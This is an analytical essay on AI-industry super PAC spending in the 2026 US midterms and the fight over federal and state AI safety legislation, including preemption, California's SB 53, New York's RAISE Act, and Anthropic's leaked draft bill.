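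After Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in Ohio, Fairshake openly took credit, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Congress then passed a law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of the spending, but President Trump also supported the industry, so the super PAC was probably not the only cause.

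The AI donors copied the advertising closely. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before a Republican primary in Texas, they spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The advertisement's closest reference to AI was its praise for Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

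### Why the method needs indifferent voters

Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy and favours regulation, explained in 2025 why this could work and when it would fail. A politician who sides with an industry against public opinion loses only the voters who care enough about the issue to change their vote. A politician who opposes the industry may face millions of dollars' worth of attacks over other issues that voters do care about. While few voters care much about the issue, siding with the industry is the safer choice, even if most voters disagree.

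As a hypothetical example, suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional race, 70% of them want AI regulated, and a candidate who opposes the industry would lose 6,000 votes because of its campaign. If only one in a thousand of those who want regulation would switch their vote over the issue, a candidate who sides with the industry would lose 210 votes. If one in twenty would switch, that candidate would lose 10,500 and would do better to oppose the industry. The two losses are equal when about one in 35 would switch.

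Eth at first expected AI firms to match the "approximate political dominance" he thought crypto had achieved, unless something changed. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, he argued that a second group, which was raising money to support regulation, had changed the situation. If that group's advertisements cancelled out the industry's attacks, the candidate in the example would no longer lose 6,000 votes by opposing the industry, and even 210 votes would be a reason to side with the public. Eth also argued that a fight between two rich groups would attract news coverage and make more voters care, and that industry support might itself become an embarrassment.

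Crypto had been an easier subject for the industry because no comparable fund opposed it and, as Weigel points out, only a small minority of Americans own any cryptocurrency. Far more people expect AI to affect their job, their children or their electricity bill.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The 2026 elections tested Eth's argument, with money spent on both sides. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, also worked for Fairshake.

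Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). The non-profit does not have to name its other donors.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that the group use it to educate the public about AI policy and not for elections, but the gift still lets the group spend more of its other money on candidates. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because a large developer that already tests its models can meet new rules more cheaply than a small competitor. While he was Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture.

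Both networks describe themselves as moderate. Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" for regulation and denied that it opposes state laws. Carson said that overriding state laws would be natural if Congress passed something comprehensive in their place. The networks therefore disagree mostly about how demanding a national law should be and whether states should stop legislating before it exists.

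### The New York primary

The networks' largest fight was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was one of many candidates for the Democratic nomination and far from the favourite. Bores had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The governor persuaded legislators to weaken the act before the state enacted it, and Leading the Future supported the weaker version. According to CNBC, the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

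On June 22, 2026, Piper called the campaign by the super PAC Leading the Future a spectacular failure. Bores, the candidate it had targeted, lost the next day, finishing a close second to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. The super PAC had kept Bores out of Congress, so Piper's verdict was at least premature.

But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million opposing one supporter of AI regulation, and another had won. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who favoured a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". According to a news report reposted by Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, an unnamed person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy thought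 the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

The method depends on reputation. Fairshake boasted about Brown's defeat so that other politicians would fear it. Leading the Future would have had the same reason to boast, so its silence suggests it didn't think people would believe it had beaten Bores.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...". The publicity probably helped, but groups that favour regulation also spent heavily to support him. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, and Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all such groups. That much advertising could explain much of his rise, especially in a primary.

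AI groups supporting Bores outspent his opponents by roughly two to one, but he still lost. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Bores's supporters had wanted to be able to say they had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Kovacevich's group represents the other side of the argument, but he is right that the race was a disappointment for Public First as well.

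### South Carolina and the retreat to safe seats

After New York, Leading the Future spent cautiously. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into general election races and reported $34 million in the bank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of official filings. Its general election spending eventually rose to about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Although the group had set out to discourage regulation, it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

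South Carolina was the exception. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million helping the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Stan. This was the most the AI industry spent on any competitive general election race. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Some of the network's own donors had lost enthusiasm by then. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, but in June Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more than the first $25 million. He wrote that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). OpenAI had already announced that no outside political group spoke for it. Some of its employees pledged more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing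 super PAC. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September.

In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The conservative site Townhall called this an admission in Charles (2026), *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. Altman was well placed to know what his colleagues' money had achieved. But his remark is weak evidence about the final result, because it helped OpenAI distance itself from an unpopular super PAC and he made it a month before the general election.

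In his analysis for The Intercept, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. That may explain Leading the Future's caution, but not Public First's, since Public First had public opinion on its side. Public First spent nothing on general election races until late October and had spent only $1.1 million by October 26, although it also gave $3 million to a separate super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian advocate of AI safety laws. Part of the drop in spending after the primaries is probably ordinary strategy, because most congressional seats are safe for one party and advertising has more effect in the primaries that decide who holds them.

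### What the different totals count

Published figures for AI political money in 2026 range from $44 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations, whether or not the recipient groups had spent them. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker run by the news site Transformer, which counts what super PACs spent for or against candidates. The writer Molly White's tracker covers both AI and crypto.

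| Amount | What it counts | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| $44 million | Spending by the two main networks to the end of June | CNBC |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in primaries | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs to November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI donors to political groups | Campaign Legal Center |
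| Over $200 million | Money the two main networks said they had raised | CNBC |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and crypto super PACs together | White |

The $79 million comes from White's tracker. It is consistent with the $250 million total, because crypto groups spent about $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million. The two trackers differ by nearly $7 million, probably because they classify some committees differently. White's figure for South Carolina was nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election, and Stan's figure a day later was $4.8 million.

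Amounts raised are harder to check. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but the figure in the news report that Encode AI reposted was more than $75 million. Pledges such as Brockman's second $25 million may explain part of the gap. The federal spending totals all exclude most of the $65 million that Meta put into its own committees, because those committees were mainly for state elections.

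Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, so the public cannot see which advertisers and consultants received it. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint in May, arguing that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission has too few members to act on the complaint.

Gage's breakdown shows that groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million, while those favouring a lighter approach spent $27.9 million. About three-fifths of the money this tracker counted therefore supported stricter rules, and a good part of that came from people who work in AI. Eth had thought that groups favouring regulation could compete with less money than their opponents, but they ended up with more.

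### Why win rates mean little

Both networks' candidates did very well in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost, and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Neither record shows that the money helped, because a group that picked 28 favourites, each with a 95% chance of winning, should expect about 27 to win even if it spent nothing.

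White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. The group gets a flattering statistic, and the candidate may feel grateful. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had supported the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close forecasters expected them to be and found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

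A win rate also counts a small donation to a safe incumbent the same as spending on the most expensive race in the country. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and crypto groups together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called in the first results, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But Ohio alone accounted for $64 million, so most of the losing money was crypto's, and the figures are a poor measure of how AI groups did. White also counts a Democratic win in Colorado as a success for AI money, although it was Public First that had opposed the defeated Republican.

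Groups favouring regulation can make equally misleading claims. Gage reports that all 11 candidates attacked by two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six of them, all Republicans in close races, in a year when Democrats won most such races.

### The Democratic wave

The Democrats won by so much that it is very hard to tell what AI money or hostility to AI contributed. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) expected the party to finish with as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, by some measures its best result since Watergate. Democrats won in places that had seemed hopeless, with or without AI spending. Among the Republicans who lost, AI groups had spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina and only $81,000 on Senator Roger Marshall in Kansas.

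Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Kovacevich, whose group has had backing from Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, disagreed, warning against confusing "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them*). He pointed out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed bans on data centres had won more often than those who supported them. This comparison is unreliable, because candidates may have chosen their positions according to how safe their states were.

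The polls partly support each side. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can call many issues major and still vote for their usual party. In the October AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Some voters may have punished Republicans for Trump's resistance to slowing AI down. Hashim, whose site often supports AI regulation, still concluded that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

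The votes on data centres are clearer evidence of hostility because voters were deciding on the subject directly, and 40 of the 41 went against the industry. But they do not show that the same people would abandon their party over a bill on testing AI models. Salience had clearly risen since 2024, but nobody knows whether it had risen enough for Eth's calculation to favour regulation in a normal year.

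### Frightening legislators without winning

A super PAC can lose races and still influence policy if other politicians want to avoid being its next target. Shortly before the New York primary, White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the groups were mainly sending a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). A politician studying Bores's defeat might not care that Lasher held similar views, and might simply conclude that writing an AI law brings $8 million of attacks and that few candidates can count on having twice as much spent in their favour.

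Even unspent money can have this effect. Leading the Future's network had $31 million in reserve in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and just over $20 million left after the election. Any member of Congress could be the target while the money is unspent, whereas spending it in one district would frighten one candidate. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes the view that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing".

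The threat works only if politicians believe it, however, and the election results made it less believable. Brown's return to the Senate showed that a politician can survive even the largest campaign of this kind. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won a state Senate race after criticising AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop an AI bill. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI and won a seat in the US Senate. Carson told CNBC that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress, which suggests that the threat was not deterring legislators.

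But these are only the politicians who spoke up, and the ones who decided to say nothing left no record of having changed their minds. Introducing a bill is also much less risky for a legislator than forcing a vote on it or refusing to accept a weaker version. Deterrence could therefore still affect what happens in committees, even if it hasn't stopped politicians from speaking out or introducing bills.

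### What a better test would look like

Researchers could test whether AI money wins votes by measuring the gap between each candidate's result and what forecasters expected before the money arrived. They would then compare this gap for AI-funded candidates with the gap for others from the same party who faced similar odds in the same year. A national wave should affect both groups about equally, so the comparison would remove most of its effect. The results could still be misleading because super PACs choose whom to support, perhaps using information that forecasters don't have.

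Researchers can get round this by using the borders of television markets, which often run through a congressional district, so neighbours with the same candidates see different advertisements. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti used such borders in a 2018 study of presidential elections and found that advertising affected the candidates' shares of the vote but hardly changed turnout. A super PAC could get even better evidence. If it liked 30 similar candidates and could afford to help 15, it could choose the 15 at random and compare the two groups after the election. Its donors would want to know the result, though the super PAC might not publish it.

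In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign. Guardrails Alliance, which spends against such candidates, commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much one fact about a hypothetical candidate would matter to them. A better survey would describe the same candidate to everyone but mention the AI money to only a random half. Testing oil and crypto money the same way would show whether voters object to AI firms in particular or to any rich industry.

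Researchers could test whether Leading the Future deterred politicians by comparing state legislators who were planning to run for Congress when it named Bores as its target in November 2025 with those who were not. Only the first group had reason to fear becoming a target. Researchers could measure how often each group sponsored AI bills, spoke about AI or mentioned it on their websites before and after that date. If those running for Congress did so less often afterward while their colleagues did not change, that would suggest the threat worked, even though Leading the Future gained so little from the Bores race itself.

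## What AI firms have asked of lawmakers and what they have got

Since 2025 most of the AI industry has mainly wanted Congress to pass a national law that would override the states' own AI laws (preemption). Congress has not passed one, although spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). AI firms have had more success in the states, where bills tended to lose their strictest provisions before becoming law.

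### Four attempts at preemption

The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Trade groups for the big technology companies lobbied for it. The moratorium would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, child-safety groups and Anthropic. On July 1 the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

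Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, its chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise on a five-year version collapsed. Once the measure was certain to fail, senators who wanted a narrower one had little reason to vote to keep it.

Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left preemption out. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order gave the industry the president's support but not the law it wanted, because only Congress or a court can cancel a state law.

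The fourth attempt, the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced state laws on the most advanced models but offered federal requirements in return, including outside evaluation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. By December Trahan had revised the bill so that stronger state laws would survive, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor.

Uber had much more success with a similar request, persuading dozens of state legislatures to override city rules on ride-hailing. One reason is that cities can do little to resist their own state's legislature, whereas states have governors and senators who can resist Congress. Uber could also call on its riders for support, and AI firms have no comparable group on this issue.

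### What California and New York left out

California's first attempt at a law on advanced AI was SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made several of them, including removing the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

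A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while industry groups opposed it. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. It got part of what it asked for, since a company can meet the incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal one. An earlier version of SB 53 had required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

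New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its most important provision barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Technology investors and trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the act. She signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a stricter deadline than California for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

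Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reported that news of Hochul's plan to weaken the act came shortly after a super PAC began running advertisements against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores. The timing shows little about what the advertisements achieved, because they attacked Bores's campaign for Congress, not Hochul, and she could also have been responding to lobbyists, California's example or the risk of a federal lawsuit.

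Both states kept disclosure rules for companies and dropped the rules that would have let an outsider check a model or stop its release. Industry pressure was probably one of the reasons in both cases. These were considerable gains for the firms, and neither needed a vote that the public would notice. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final New York law.

### The bills before Congress

The provisions that the states dropped have since returned in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced AI that were pending as of December 4, 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress until it leaked in October.

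| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could block one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overridden on advanced AI |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Through the new regulator | Kept |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | By refusing approval before release | Kept |
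| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | By order of the commerce secretary | Kept |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. Developers would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills.

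The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it falls short of the minimum that a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen requested from the Senate in September. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the coalition asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws.

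The firms that wanted preemption have therefore lost ground since July, when even the main safety bill included it. But bills often change before they pass. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were both stronger at first. Firms have had little time to lobby on the new texts, and Republicans could ask for preemption in exchange for their votes.

### When nothing passes

Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had separate proposals for an AI "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and safety rules, but none had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

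Whether this counts as a success for AI firms depends on what they wanted. Each year without a federal law benefits a firm that mainly fears a federal licence, an audit it cannot control or new liability, but it hurts a firm that wants one national rulebook, because California's and New York's laws stay in place and other states can add their own. A single firm can be in both positions if it prefers a weak national law to none, and none to a strict one. The California and New York laws ask fairly little of large developers, so the lack of federal preemption has probably done them little harm so far. It would hurt them more if states began to require audits or block models.

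Congress's inaction is also poor evidence of the firms' influence, because Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no rich industry opposes. But the firms' arguments may have had some effect. When AI executives called for limits in September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on AI development, warned about China and said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Companies had spent years telling politicians much the same thing, but by September some of them were asking for more regulation and could not get it.

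Developers face government constraints even without a law. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's proposal to require approval before release as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A White House task force has also given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. This informal system suits firms on good terms with the president, but a firm that has fallen out with him, as Anthropic did over its Pentagon contract, has more to gain from a law that limits what officials can demand.

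### Companies that ask for limits

Some AI firms and many of their employees have asked for restrictions on their own work. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would make a slowdown possible without starting one. Many of the signatories probably own shares in their employers, so they could lose money if governments used the tools.

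On September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A few days later, ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, is more specific. It still opposes stopping or pausing AI development but sets out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's release, or even its training.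 A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one.

The waiting period matters most for the pace of AI, because AI systems already do part of the research that improves them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a waiting period starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, and stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress.

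On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so how much their proposal would slow developers depends on where the limits are and who enforces them. Brockman had also helped fund the super PAC that attacked Bores, so he has paid for a campaign against one kind of AI regulation while asking for another.

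Google DeepMind joined the calls for strict limits that day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen 2026). Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry 2026). Lawmakers and White House officials already regarded AI leaders as a political liability before these appeals (Curi 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

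### Anthropic's leaked bill

Six weeks before Amodei's second essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. In it, Anthropic asked for much less than Amodei did in the essay. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

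Even then, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge, who would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risks.

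Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the original FRONTIER Act, which also overrode state laws but required evaluators to meet federal standards. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the company they were assessing, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department would have no power to tighten the rules later, so doing that would take another act of Congress. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

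Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. His explanation is plausible for the waiting period, which Amodei had only recently begun to discuss in public. It is less plausible for the evaluators, because the FRONTIER Act already included standards for them in July.

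Amodei's second essay takes a different position on state laws. He writes that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Anthropic may have changed its mind, given way to its critics or asked for more in public than it expected to get. A revised draft would help to show which, because "most areas" could still leave out the laws that Anthropic most wants to escape.

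### Sincere concern or regulatory capture

David Sacks again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture over Amodei's November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The charge is that Anthropic wants rules that favour it over smaller competitors, overseen by an agency that would depend on its expertise. In September Sacks had told Amodei that Anthropic could slow down on its own. Writers on the left share the suspicion but want AI regulated. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it.

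The obvious answer to Sacks's challenge is that a firm that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. This is a standard reason for wanting a law that applies to everyone. It also means that a firm can ask for a slowdown without giving anything up until the law passes, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motives.

If AI firms are seeking regulatory capture, we would expect them to support rules that match what they already do, ask for preemption, resist liability, and prefer evaluators whom they choose and pay. We would also expect them to lose interest in a bill once it contains a penalty that could hurt them. If they are sincerely worried about AI's risks, we would expect them to accept enforcement by people they do not control, support rules that bind the leading developer as strictly as anyone else, and tell legislators the same things in private that they say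 in public.

Neither reading fully explains Anthropic's record. Its leaked draft looks like capture because it includes preemption and lightly regulated evaluators. Its support for SB 53, which most of the industry opposed, is consistent with both readings, since the company already did much of what the law requires. Amodei's position on liability is harder to explain as capture. The waiting period would apply to companies with the most capable models, so it would also be an odd way to hold back small rivals. California's heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do not directly burden a start-up.

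A slowdown could still benefit the leaders commercially. If all of them waited 60 days, each could spend less on computing power without losing its position. Competition law normally prevents rivals from agreeing to such a delay, and Saunders reports that the companies had asked for an antitrust bill. A firm as short of money as OpenAI might welcome a slowdown even if it had no safety concerns.

Anthropic may also be protecting itself from the government more than from competitors. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to approve any order against it. But requiring a judge's approval would also protect a reckless company from a responsible official. A firm can be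 sincerely worried about AI and still ask for a law that protects it, so evidence for one motive does not rule out the other.

### Facebook's requests for regulation

In March 2019, a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Facebook later ran advertisements asking for updated regulation. In 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that platforms should keep their protection from liability for what users post only if they had systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems, which a small competitor might have struggled to build. A trade group that Facebook belonged to also wanted a federal privacy law that would override California's.

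Congress passed neither a general privacy law nor Zuckerberg's proposed change. Facebook therefore did not get the national law it had asked for, but it avoided a stricter one and remained subject to California's rules. AI firms are in the same position now. Asking had also improved Facebook's image. This precedent is the best reason to be sceptical of AI firms' requests.

Technology companies disagreed about regulation before AI firms did. In 2018 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called for a strict privacy law and criticised businesses that made money from personal data. This was a safe position for Apple because its business was selling phones. Anthropic similarly attracts customers and recruits by presenting itself as the careful AI company.

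Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for the government to have the power to stop his company's products and slow their improvement, and OpenAI has asked for limits on the technology it is trying to build. Facebook never asked for the government to have such power over its products. This difference matters politically only if the requests change what the firms lobby for or what legislators are willing to pass.

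### Europe already has a law

The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models directly. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. Firms tried to soften these rules, and OpenAI lobbied the EU while it was writing the AI Act. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to it. Culpepper and Thelen's theory suggests that the Commission, because it is unelected, will treat firms more strictly than legislators do. Its first decisions on fines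 and market access will test this.

### Votes that would tell the readings apart

The SAFE AI Act would be a good test of the capture reading, because it would let officials impose the sort of limits Amodei, Altman and Brockman have requested. If Anthropic and OpenAI endorse the bill with its liability rules and government evaluators intact, and ask Congress to shorten the 18-month delay, the capture reading will look much weaker. It will look stronger if they praise the bill's aims but ask for preemption, the right to choose their evaluators, and a requirement that officials get a court order before blocking a model. Amendments in committee would be especially informative, because a company can use them to weaken a bill without publicly opposing it.

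Firms that want a federal law will also have to persuade Republicans. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a strict bill would have to survive a veto by President Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If Democrats hold 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, as the highest forecasts suggested after the election, they would need 29 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A company that believed its own warnings would lobby those 40 Republicans. Lobbying disclosures would show which bills it worked on but not which side it took, so researchers would also need lawmakers' accounts or leaked drafts.

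State rules may provide evidence sooner. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its new office will have to decide how much developers must reveal. Companies that support transparency in public could ask the office to keep most of their reports confidential. Another state could also try to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, a provision that New York removed. Amodei has asked for the federal government to have much the same power, and if he means what he wrote about states going further, Anthropic should at least not oppose such a bill.
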